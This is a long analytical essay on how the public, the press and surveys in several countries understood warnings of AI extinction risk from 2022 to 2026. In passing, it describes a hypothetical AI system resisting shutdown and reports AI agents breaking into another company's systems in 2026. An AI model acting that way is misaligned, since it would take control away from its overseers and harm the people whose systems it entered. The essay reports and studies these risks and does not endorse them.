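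More than 350 people signed the statement at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not. The signatories agreed that the risk deserved attention, but they may have had different dangers in mind, such as engineered viruses or a system that nobody could switch off. Roose noted that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining" how AI would do so much damage.

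Some early coverage was suspicious of the statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy, and other critics thought talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing.

### From "alongside" to "on a par with"

The statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without claiming that the three are equally dangerous. A city can prioritise both flood defences and street lighting without thinking that darkness is as deadly as a flood. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote in the New York Times that the signatories wanted society to treat AI as a risk "on a par with" the other two, and Fortune (2023) described threats to human survival "on par with" them.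 Zahn's ABC News article, *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023), used the phrase "like pandemics and nuclear war" in its headline.

Most people therefore heard a stronger claim than the experts had signed. The organisers can hardly blame journalists, having made the same change in their own headline.

### What the two comparisons explain and what they hide

In the theory of social representations, a group usually finds its own anchor, a familiar thing through which it understands something new. Scientists who hoped that Austrians would compare synthetic biology with nanotechnology found that the comparison hardly came up. The extinction statement was an attempt to choose the public's anchor in advance by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers people already took seriously.

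The comparison with nuclear war conveys the scale of the danger and the idea that governments are responsible for preventing it, since nobody expects households to protect themselves from nuclear war by being careful. It also suggests remedies, such as treaties and inspectors. In the week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

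The comparison with pandemics adds the idea that a danger can cross borders and reach everyone, including people who had nothing to do with its origin. By 2023 almost every adult had lived through a pandemic. The comparison also supports preparing early. Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's press release that the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

No pandemic or nuclear war has wiped out humanity, but people can start from COVID-19 or Hiroshima and imagine something much worse. In 2023 there was no smaller AI disaster to start from. People also know roughly how a virus or a bomb kills, whereas the experts had not agreed on how AI would kill people.

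The comparisons also obscure what is distinctive about loss of control, which is that an AI system could make its own plans and resist attempts to stop it. A nuclear weapon does not choose its target, and a virus does not try to stop anyone from developing a vaccine. Both comparisons fit the misuse of AI better, since a person could use it to start a war or design a virus. Someone who relies on them may conclude that AI is dangerous only if the wrong people control it.

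Nuclear war and pandemics are also events that almost nobody wants, while AI is a product that people use and companies sell. Nuclear power, which also offers benefits and has opponents who fear a disaster, would have been a closer match in this respect, but it would have conveyed the risk of extinction much less effectively.

Researchers who study AI policy use the nuclear comparison more carefully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed their work and found that they often discuss the differences and use the comparison in ways that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. One use is to show that bold policies are conceivable. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in the 1940s, which is a precedent for proposing an international monopoly on the computing power behind AI. *Three Lenses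 on the AI Revolution* (2025) says that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and that the main difference is how fast it spreads. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while anyone with suitable computers can copy an AI model once its files are public.

The history of nuclear physics also offers a reply to people who think the danger is fanciful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible, but it is not evidence for any particular prediction about AI, because experts have also dismissed many things that never happened.

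Moscovici's two processes, anchoring and objectification, help to explain why the statement was easy to repeat but hard to picture. It anchored AI in the category of global catastrophes, but it did not objectify the danger by giving it a concrete image, like the mushroom cloud for nuclear war or the crowded hospital ward for pandemics. Readers who wanted an image of extinction by AI had to look elsewhere, and the easiest one to find still came from films.

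### More warnings, but few details

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after.

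The researchers used software to identify semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that named AI. In linguistics, a semantic frame is the type of situation that a word brings to mind, with its usual roles. The verb "warn", for instance, brings to mind someone who gives a warning and something the warning is about. Semantic frames are different from framing by journalists.

The researchers picked out 19 frames related to danger. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The table shows how often eight of these frames appeared per 100,000 frames of every kind, calculated from the researchers' published counts.

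| Frame | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 76 | 228 | Yes |
| Risky situation | 237 | 443 | Yes |
| Being at risk | 225 | 311 | Yes |
| Killing | 92 | 116 | No |
| Destroying | 51 | 57 | No |
| Weapon | 112 | 114 | No |
| Catastrophe | 133 | 119 | No |
| Predicament (mostly the word "problem") | 200 | 122 | Yes |

Warnings became three times as common, and mentions of risky situations nearly twice as common. Words for the possible harms, such as killing or destruction, barely changed as a share of the language about AI. Readers still saw them more often, because there were six times as many articles.

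Two of the researchers also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one researcher's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, which ChatGPT had made easier. But the share about a very broad or unspecified threat also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. Ryazanov and colleagues noticed that journalists increasingly wrote of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without saying what they were.

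The researchers looked at each sentence on its own, which weakens this finding. A journalist may write "experts warn of the risks of AI" and explain the risks in the next sentence without naming AI again. This could make the coverage in both periods look vaguer than it was, but it does not easily explain why the share of vague sentences doubled.

The extinction statement cannot explain it either, because the researchers stopped collecting articles on 31 May 2023, one day after the statement came out. The pause letter may have contributed, but journalists were already writing about AI risk in general terms when the experts published their one-sentence statement, which was also general. About 1.9% of articles in each period mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks), one of the more specific ideas behind the warnings.

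Coverage became more fearful in some newspapers but not in others. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo compared 1,682 headlines published by ten European and American newspapers over almost the same twelve months. The number of AI headlines grew about fivefold, and negative ones became more common, but positive headlines still outnumbered them. An index of "AI anxiety" rose by 61% in regional papers and fell by 7% in national ones. Some of the regional papers had written little about AI before ChatGPT and may have had nobody on staff who knew the subject.

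A headline scores higher on the index if it asks a question, uses the future tense or makes AI the subject of a verb such as "decides". Some of these features are just ways of attracting clicks. The researchers also consider it a distortion to portray AI as autonomous, but experts who warn about loss of control think that portrayal could become accurate. A headline could therefore score high on anxiety because it described their warning correctly.

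### Which AI risks the world's press reports

Extinction was not the main danger in AI news, even after the statement. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, using the AI model GPT-4o to find and sort the harms in each article. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, a category that included loss of control. Most AI articles in the sample reported no harm, so those covering existential risks made up just under 3% of the total.

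The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. It was also higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), but this modest difference could depend on which outlets were sampled. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls.

A related study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), looked more closely at six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles about negative effects of AI and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The study did not count extinction separately but included it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also covered ordinary chatbot errors and appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Allaham and colleagues give examples in this category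 of right-leaning American outlets writing about the destruction of humanity and left-leaning ones writing about ChatGPT's weak safeguards. Readers of these outlets could therefore mean quite different things when they say they have read about AI safety.

The differences between countries also suggest that one statement may not have reached everyone in the same way. Both studies covered only English-language outlets, so they provide little evidence about what most people in India or Israel, for example, read in other languages.

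### Why most Americans agreed with the statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 American adults online about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its release, and adjusted the results to match the population. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

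The result shows that most Americans did not find the idea of extinction from AI too absurd to endorse. Exactly what they were endorsing is less clear, because the statement implies that AI could cause extinction, that preventing this should be a global priority, and that the risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could agree because one of these ideas seemed right and pay little attention to the others. Respondents also didn't have to weigh any trade-offs, because the question did not mention money, slower progress or other problems that would have to wait.

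About 68% of the same people said that they worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, compared with 71% in April. People can worry little about a risk from day to day and still want governments to prevent it, as with nuclear war.

Americans' estimates of the probability of extinction depended heavily on how the question was asked. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The group's previous survey, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), offered a scale of words instead, and an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". Few people would describe a 15% chance of dying in an operation that way. It is more plausible that many Americans had no definite probability in mind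 than that they changed their minds in a few weeks.

### What the objectors said

In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement into categories. A comment could fall into more than one category.

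| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many who gave the most common reason objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Another accepted that AI "isn't inherently good" but thought it unfair to put it on the same scale as large world crises. Like the headline writers, they took the statement to mean the dangers were equal. Others named a problem the statement had left out, most often climate change. Among objectors, 43.3% of those younger than the median age gave other priorities as a reason, compared with 27.8% of those who were older.

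The comparison with nuclear war showed how serious the experts thought the danger was, but it also encouraged people to rank AI against something they already feared more. Rethink Priorities points out that people who objected for this reason might still support action on AI. The survey cannot show whether the comparison lost more people than it won over, because everyone read the same sentence. Testing that would take an experiment in which some people read a version without the comparison.

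People who said "not yet" often treated this as settling the matter. One said that Siri could not even take down text messages reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". These are sensible reasons to doubt an immediate catastrophe, but the statement did not give a date. Its supporters want action before AI becomes that capable, and many objectors did not address that argument. The comparison with pandemics might have helped here, since people prepare for a pandemic before it arrives, but the objectors who mentioned pandemics mostly said that pandemics were worse.

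A few comments showed where an explanation of how AI could cause extinction would have made a difference. One person, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, could not see why people would be unable to shut off a dangerous computer. Experts answer that a capable system may find ways to prevent this, but the 22-word statement did not include that explanation. Only 2.9% of objectors dismissed the warning as science fiction, so ridicule was a smaller obstacle than many people who warn about AI had feared.

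These figures come from 342 people in an online panel and were not adjusted to match the population. People may also not give their real reasons. Someone who simply finds the idea of extinction unpleasant might instead write that climate change is more urgent, which sounds like a better reason.

### What people name without a prompt

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain, without mentioning AI, to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table compares the results with a 2023 YouGov poll, which asked people in Britain to choose up to three causes from a list.

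| Cause of extinction | Named without a prompt, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, two of the three dangers that come to mind most readily, but only about one person in eleven thought of AI unprompted. Nearly twice as many chose it from a list, even though people picked only about two causes each from the list, while nearly everyone in the open survey named three. Because people picked fewer causes, most of the other percentages were lower in the list version, as expected. Nuclear war was the exception, probably because many people in the open survey wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately.

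A list of possible dangers reminds people of ones they would not have thought of. In the YouGov poll, the extinction of bees came level with AI at 17%, though hardly anyone would name bees first if asked what might end humanity. A statement to agree or disagree with prompts people more strongly than a list, because it presents one danger without the others. The 59% of Americans and the 9% of Britons therefore answered different questions, and the difference between the countries probably explains only a small part of the gap.

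American answers to an open question were similar in the same period. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction. The share naming AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. The extinction statement came out between the two April surveys, but with samples this small, chance could explain a rise of three points. AI was therefore still not a common answer nearly a year after the headlines of May 2023. The share reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, calls the method rough because some participants did not take every question seriously, and trusts the trend more than any single figure.

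### No opinion, or an opinion that rarely comes to mind?

Perhaps most people have no real opinion about extinction from AI and make one up when a pollster asks. If so, their answers should vary greatly with the wording and have little reasoning behind them. The probability estimates fit this description well, as do the American polls from before ChatGPT, whose results also depended heavily on the wording.

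But people who do not mention the risk unprompted may still have an opinion about it. AI researchers, who have certainly thought about their own field, show a similar gap because they take the risk seriously but think of other problems first.

Many of the American objectors said much the same in their own words. Someone who writes that AI deserves attention after climate change has an opinion about AI, including how important it is. Daily worry about AI was also nearly the same in April and June 2023, although the extinction statement came out in between. This is weaker evidence, because answers that people invented on the spot could also produce a stable average.

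Rethink Priorities suggests another explanation for the British figures, which is that some people thought of AI but left it out because they were afraid of looking silly. A list would remove that fear by showing that AI was an acceptable answer. This may explain part of the gap, but probably not much, since people typed their answers into an online form without an interviewer present.

The best explanation depends on the question. Most people do not seem to have a probability of extinction in mind before they are asked, so the percentages they give reveal little about what they already believed. They are more likely to hold a general view that AI could be dangerous and that somebody should deal with it, though they seldom think about it. Even this is uncertain for the 59% who agreed with the statement, because nobody has analysed their reasons as closely as the objectors'. Rethink Priorities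 found that in its follow-up survey, many comments from people who agreed merely repeated that AI was a risk, much as the news had begun to do.

Pollsters could test the two explanations by asking the same people again a month later. If most of those who agreed the first time agreed again, they probably had an opinion, even if they never mentioned AI when asked an open question. If many switched sides without any major news in between, their first answers were probably guesses. Pollsters could also add an invented danger to the list of causes of extinction. The share of people who chose it would show how much of AI's 17% might come from its being on the list.

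## How people pictured AI once they were using it, 2022 to 2026

Some Americans who disagreed with the extinction statement in 2023 argued from their own experience with AI. One had a phone assistant that could not reliably take down a text message. ChatGPT gave far more people this kind of experience. They could hear on the news that AI might escape human control and then ask a chatbot to plan a dinner. During these years, researchers in several countries recorded how people described AI, mostly in their own words, so the answers give some idea of which dangers fit people's everyday picture of AI.

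### Estonia: machines compared with people

In a study published in 2023, researchers in Estonia held six focus groups with 53 people, four in Estonian and two in Russian. Most participants had no particular knowledge of technology. Each group watched a one-minute film in which a small, armed tracked vehicle drives through a forest and fires at an enemy vehicle by the roadside, with a person controlling the shot remotely. The groups then discussed AI in general, who should make decisions in war, and what it would be like to face such a vehicle.

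The researchers used software to find words that people tended to use close together, then read typical passages in context. The link between "human" and "machine" was exceptionally strong. The software also sorted the discussions into five themes: AI as a programmed machine, control, AI's place in human life, AI in war, and the development of armed machines. The researchers concluded that people make sense of AI by relating it to human beings. Participants explained what a machine was by naming what a person has and a machine lacks, above all emotions. Several worried that the vehicle would not understand a soldier who raised a hand to surrender.

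The comparison reassured some people and alarmed others. Some said that existing machines were not truly intelligent and that "behind all these technologies, there is still a man". Others feared that the vehicle, because it feels nothing, would carry out an order any person would refuse, and that nobody would then be responsible for the result. Participants also mentioned hacking and programming mistakes as reasons to withhold full autonomy. Most of these concerns are closer to misuse than to the experts' worst case, loss of control, in which a system stops obeying people.

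According to the researchers, people usually understand others by guessing at their beliefs and intentions, but have no comparable way to understand a machine, so they treat it as a sort of person as a last resort. This may be right, but the moderators had encouraged participants to compare machines with people. They asked what participants thought about decisions made by humans and by machines, and whether AI was as capable as a child of a certain age. Most participants rejected the comparison with a child, but the question still got them talking about machines and people together.

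### Greece: which words come first

Free association avoids leading questions of that kind. Gerakopoulou and Christakis (2025), in *A structural approach of the AI social representations*, asked 249 media and communication students at Greek universities to write three to five words that "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and then explain each one. The researchers sorted the 1,022 words into six categories. A third person who sorted a sample agreed with them about 90% of the time.

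Their analysis follows the psychologist Jean-Claude Abric, who divided a social representation into a core and a periphery. The core is the few elements that give a thing its meaning for a group. It comes from the group's history and values, nearly everyone in the group shares it, and it changes slowly. The periphery varies from person to person and adapts to circumstances. Someone who reads that a chatbot gave dangerous advice may add "unreliable" to the periphery and still think of AI as progress.

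Researchers look for the core among the words that many people write early. In the Greek study, the first word a person wrote scored five points, the second four, and so on. A category's score is the average for its words. Categories above average in both frequency and score count as core, those below average in both count as periphery, and the rest are ambiguous.

| Category | Typical words | Number of words | Average score | Position |
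|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | computer, algorithm, ChatGPT | 338 | 3.64 | Core |
| Future | progress, evolution, the unknown | 190 | 3.27 | Core |
| Uses | speed, help, medicine | 178 | 2.94 | Ambiguous |
| Robot | robot, humanoids, science fiction | 141 | 3.94 | Ambiguous |
| Threats | job loss, domination, war | 113 | 2.75 | Periphery |
| Human | mind, emotions, imagination | 62 | 3.06 | Periphery |

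The average category contained 170 words and scored 3.27. The article's abstract places Uses, not Human, in the periphery, but the figures do not support that. Robots were not among the most frequent answers, but students who mentioned them tended to do so right away. Gerakopoulou and Christakis see the robot as the image that makes AI familiar, because it gives an abstract intelligence a body that can break.

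Some of these positions depend on where the dividing line is drawn. "Future" is exactly on the line for score, which is the average for the six categories. If the average for all 1,022 words (3.36) is used instead, "Future" drops out of the core and only "Technology" is left, which is unsurprising for students of digital media. Writing a word early also does not prove that the meaning of AI depends on it. A stricter test would be to ask the students whether something could still be AI if it had nothing to do with the future.

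The placement of "Threats" is more certain, because it scored well below average on both measures. The category covered everything from misinformation to the death of humanity, and its words tended to come to mind last. If Abric is right about peripheries, danger is also among the parts of the picture that events could change fastest.

### Twenty metaphors for AI in the United States

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected descriptions on a much larger scale. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the survey site Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, except for four months missed for technical reasons. Each month's sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" with the metaphor they thought best described how AI works, and gave a reason. The researchers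 discarded answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, which left 11,790 answers.

Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Less common metaphors included a genie and a child (4% each), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%) and a god (1%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief. The theory of collective symbolic coping predicts that a public will eventually settle on a few images. Americans do not seem to have done so by August 2024, although people asked for a metaphor may try to be original.

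The researchers also scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". For warmth and competence, they measured how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words people associate with those qualities. Over the period, the share of human-like descriptions rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%.

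This scoring makes odd mistakes with single answers. It counted "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears", an idiom for being annoyed, as warm. Such mistakes matter less in an average of thousands of answers, and the metaphors people chose changed in the same direction as the scores. Assistants, teachers and friends became more common, while computers and search engines became less common. But robots, the category that included the Terminator, also became more common.

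People who pictured AI as warmer trusted it more. AI use, age, gender, ethnicity and the month of the survey together explained 12% of the differences in trust. The metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6%. The results for willingness to adopt AI were similar, with all these factors together explaining 18% of the differences. People who described AI as a "god" or a "brain" tended to trust it more, while those who described it as a "thief" tended to trust it much less.

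### What a tool, an assistant, a god or a thief could do wrong

Cheng and colleagues did not ask about danger, but each metaphor makes some dangers easy to imagine and others hard.

If AI is a tool, like a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, it may break or the wrong person may use it, and the remedy is to build it well and control who has it. Loss of control hardly makes sense on this view, because a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate picture than "genie" or "god", partly because it discourages misplaced trust. That is sensible advice about a chatbot that invents facts, but it is less helpful for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal.

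An assistant also chooses how to do a job, and so can misunderstand an instruction or do something the employer would have forbidden. Of the four metaphors, this one is closest to how experts describe agents. But it makes the remedy seem easy, because an employer can dismiss a bad assistant, while the warnings are about a system that nobody can shut down.

A god has far more knowledge and power than people do. One participant imagined a deity with enough data to make decisions on a grand scale but without the empathy to make them fairly. The danger is that people would have to live with its decisions. Of the four comparisons, this one is the closest to superintelligence, yet people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more than others did. Most of them seem to have pictured an all-knowing helper.

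People who call AI a thief are describing harm that has already happened, either to writers and artists whose work companies used to train AI or to employees who lost their jobs. These victims can go to court or to a union. "Thief" was the only one of the 20 metaphors with a negative average for warmth. But someone who sees AI as a thief has no particular reason to expect extinction, so even strong distrust of AI may have little to do with the experts' warnings.

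A few people did choose images of something that could escape. About 2% compared AI to a plant or another growing thing, a category the researchers describe as "potentially beyond human control". Another 2% compared it to an animal, in one case "a tame wolf". Such answers might have been more common if the question had not been about how AI works. People asked how something works will probably describe its mechanism, even if they also think it is dangerous.

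### Germany: the public expects loss of control and the academics do not

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, instead supplied the pictures themselves, writing 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years' time. A sample of 1,100 people, chosen to be representative of Germany, and 119 academic experts on AI each rated 15 randomly picked statements. For each statement, they rated how likely it was, how great a risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100, with the experts first and the public second.

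| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −61 / −30 | −78 / −43 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 / −11 | 27 / 51 | −18 / −15 | −23 / −37 |
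| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87 / 39 | −35 / 2 | 76 / 29 | 60 / 18 |
| is humorous | 44 / −18 | −60 / −23 | −1 / −7 | 32 / 10 |

The experts and the public largely agreed on which statements were more likely than others, and agreed even more closely on which were good or bad. On average, the experts considered the statements more likely, more useful and less risky than the public did. In their overall judgements, the experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them about twice as much.

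The public found some statements more likely than the experts did, with the largest gaps for the destruction of humanity, personal loneliness and loss of control. The public thought it somewhat likely that within ten years people would no longer be able to control AI, while the experts thought it somewhat unlikely. The public considered the destruction of humanity unlikely, and the experts almost ruled it out. In this study the public was more alarmed than the experts, whereas headlines about expert warnings suggest alarmed scientists and a complacent public.

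One reason is who the experts were. Brauner and colleagues found them through their own contacts, publicly listed addresses and recommendations. Most worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. Each expert rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement. AI Impacts, with a far larger sample, found that about half of researchers gave extinction or a similarly severe outcome at least a 10% chance. A researcher could give that answer and still think AI very unlikely to destroy humanity within ten years.

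The public's answers are also hard to interpret. Some people may have taken "can no longer be controlled" to mean a machine that resists being switched off, and others to mean fake videos that no government can stop. The public saw a smaller personal risk in the destruction of humanity (42) than in AI that administers justice (65) or decides on hiring and dismissals (58). People may have rated the risk of destruction as low because they did not expect it to happen, but that cannot explain why they rated its usefulness at only −29 on a scale that goes down to −100. Some of them must have misread the scale or clicked near the middle without much thought. Careless answers would also help to explain why the public's averages cover a narrower range than the experts', a difference that Brauner and colleagues attribute to the experts' more nuanced views.

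### Fear and ridicule

The German public doubted that AI would ever be intentionally funny, but people were already laughing at its mistakes. Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026), in *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*, argue that fear and ridicule are two responses to the same thing, and that people express the more plausible risks through ridicule. The three ethnographers, who work in Belgrade, collected articles about an AI apocalypse and jokes about AI failures from Serbian and foreign websites and social media in 2024 and 2025. Popular lists of failures contained more than a hundred examples, about fifty of them distinct.

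They explain the connection with the philosopher Noël Carroll's theory of horror. A monster frightens people if it is dangerous and also does not fit the categories they use to sort the world, as a zombie is both dead and alive. AI that might escape human control is dangerous, and it is also a machine that seems to have a mind. If people stop believing in the danger, they are left with something that does not fit their categories, which is a common source of humour.

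Trifunović and colleagues found three kinds of joke. The first is about mistakes AI makes without being tricked, as when ChatGPT identified a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek as the Mona Lisa, or Google's chatbot recommended petrol to spice up spaghetti sauce. In the second, people trick the AI into a mistake. For example, a Serbian song has a line about a man who wandered all night and got drunk, "pa se napio". Split differently, the words seem to describe a dog, "pas", called Enapio. When someone asked ChatGPT what breed Enapio was, it replied that he was a mongrel.

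The third kind of joke is about people who trusted AI when they should not have. A lawyer cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Two American newspapers printed a summer reading list that included books that did not exist. A chatbot for businesses in New York told them they could serve food that rodents had nibbled. Jokes like these are also warnings. They spread quickly, they come from people who have used the technology, and others can learn from them what to check.

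The apocalyptic story, by contrast, comes from technology companies and some experts, and concerns systems that do not exist yet. Trifunović and colleagues think that promoting it may have harmed efforts to control other risks. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the summit's head dismissed apocalyptic risks as science fiction, and AI safety of every kind became a side issue. This is weak evidence that the story caused harm, because it is only one summit and governments that wanted to attract AI companies had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Trifunović and colleagues also object to reserving the term "existential risk" for threats to all humanity, because a disaster can threaten the existence of a single community. They are right that it can, but a separate name for the end of humanity is still useful.

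The study is right that the jokes contain information about risk, which a survey of attitudes would probably miss. Its claim about plausibility is weaker. Invented court cases are certainly more plausible than extinction, because they have already happened. Most people who warn about extinction would agree, but would add that a less likely event can matter more if it is much worse and irreversible. The study also has no evidence about how audiences took the jokes. One list in the collection promised failures "that prove we're safe from robot overlords (for now)". A reader who believed that would have become more careful about the failures on the list but less worried about losing control of AI.

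### The jokes after the models improved

Many of the jokes have dated quickly. People laughed at pictures of hands with six fingers and at chatbots that failed simple questions, but by late 2026 the leading systems rarely made such mistakes. This improvement affects the three kinds of joke differently.

As AI makes fewer plain errors, there is less to joke about, and the advice in the jokes becomes harder to follow. A lawyer who finds that one citation in three is false will check them all, but if only one in a thousand is false, most lawyers will stop checking, and the false one may reach the judge. Ridicule of people who trust AI too much could therefore outlast ridicule of AI itself, since users are more likely to be unprepared for a rare mistake. To that extent, Trifunović and colleagues identified a risk that better models do not remove.

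The other message in the jokes, that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, is no longer convincing. It sounded convincing while the best-known systems could not count fingers, but it was always a poor reply to the warnings, which are about what AI might become. The danger of losing control of AI grows with its ability. The agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 did harm because they were good at something, and jokes about incompetence cannot convey that risk.

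Carroll's theory fits this better than the claim about plausibility does. If people laugh at a monster because the danger has gone, they should stop laughing when the danger returns. Trifunović and colleagues say that laughter turns back into fear just as easily, though they mean fear of relying on flawed technology. Researchers could test the theory by collecting the same kinds of lists every year. If jokes about AI became rarer as its mistakes did, the jokes were mainly about the mistakes. If people kept joking about AI they considered dangerous, the humour would need another explanation, such as a wish to make a frightening thing feel manageable.

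### Does everyday use make the warnings less believable?

There are good reasons to expect that using AI changes how people picture it. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) argues that people's views of AI depend on their closeness to it, their knowledge of it, how the media present it, and whether they are thinking of a specific use or AI in general. The researchers blame much of the fear on poor education about what AI can and cannot do, which is the deficit model again. They offer no new data, and two of the three work for a company that sells AI risk management. But risk research gives their view some support, because individuals tend to see less risk where they see more benefit, and most regular users presumably see some benefit.

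The American metaphor study fits this too, since use of AI was the strongest predictor of trust. But it is equally possible that people who already trusted AI were more willing to use it. The study also measured use roughly, by whether people had heard of or used eight names, one of which, Anthropic, is a company and not a product. And someone can trust a chatbot and still believe the warnings about advanced AI.

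Using AI can also make the warnings more believable. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analyses online posts by chatbot users, some of whom feared extinction or a life under total technological domination. One had concluded that a system's instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses". This person reasoned that if such tendencies grew with a system's power, future systems might "use people instead of helping them". The experts reason in a similar way, from what a weak system does to what a strong one would do. However, people who write such posts are unlikely to be typical users, and some may have been afraid before they used a chatbot.

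A third possibility is that use changes how people judge the product they are using but not their wider views. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which people saw prompts about risks while they used chatbots as usual. They came to regard the answers as less likely to be correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. Of the 45 participants who gave follow-up accounts, 13 said their view of chatbots' trustworthiness had stayed the same. If repeated reminders about errors do not change people's opinion of chatbots in general, ordinary use may have little effect on their views about an AI catastrophe. But the trial lasted only about two weeks, and the prompts were not about catastrophe.

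Many users have mixed views of AI. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, 53% thought AI had both good and bad effects on society, 38% thought it was mainly good and 9% thought it was mainly bad. Students who thought it was mainly good trusted ChatGPT most. Those with a negative view trusted it about as much as those with a mixed view, so people who think AI is bad for society don't necessarily have a low opinion of the chatbot.

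Changes over time also suggest that people can warm to AI and fear it more in the same period. While Americans' metaphors for AI were becoming warmer, the share of respondents who named it as a possible cause of human extinction in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys did not fall, and it has more than doubled since. News coverage changed at the same time as people's use of AI, so these small surveys cannot show how using AI affected people's fears. But they make it unlikely that growing familiarity fully offset other influences.

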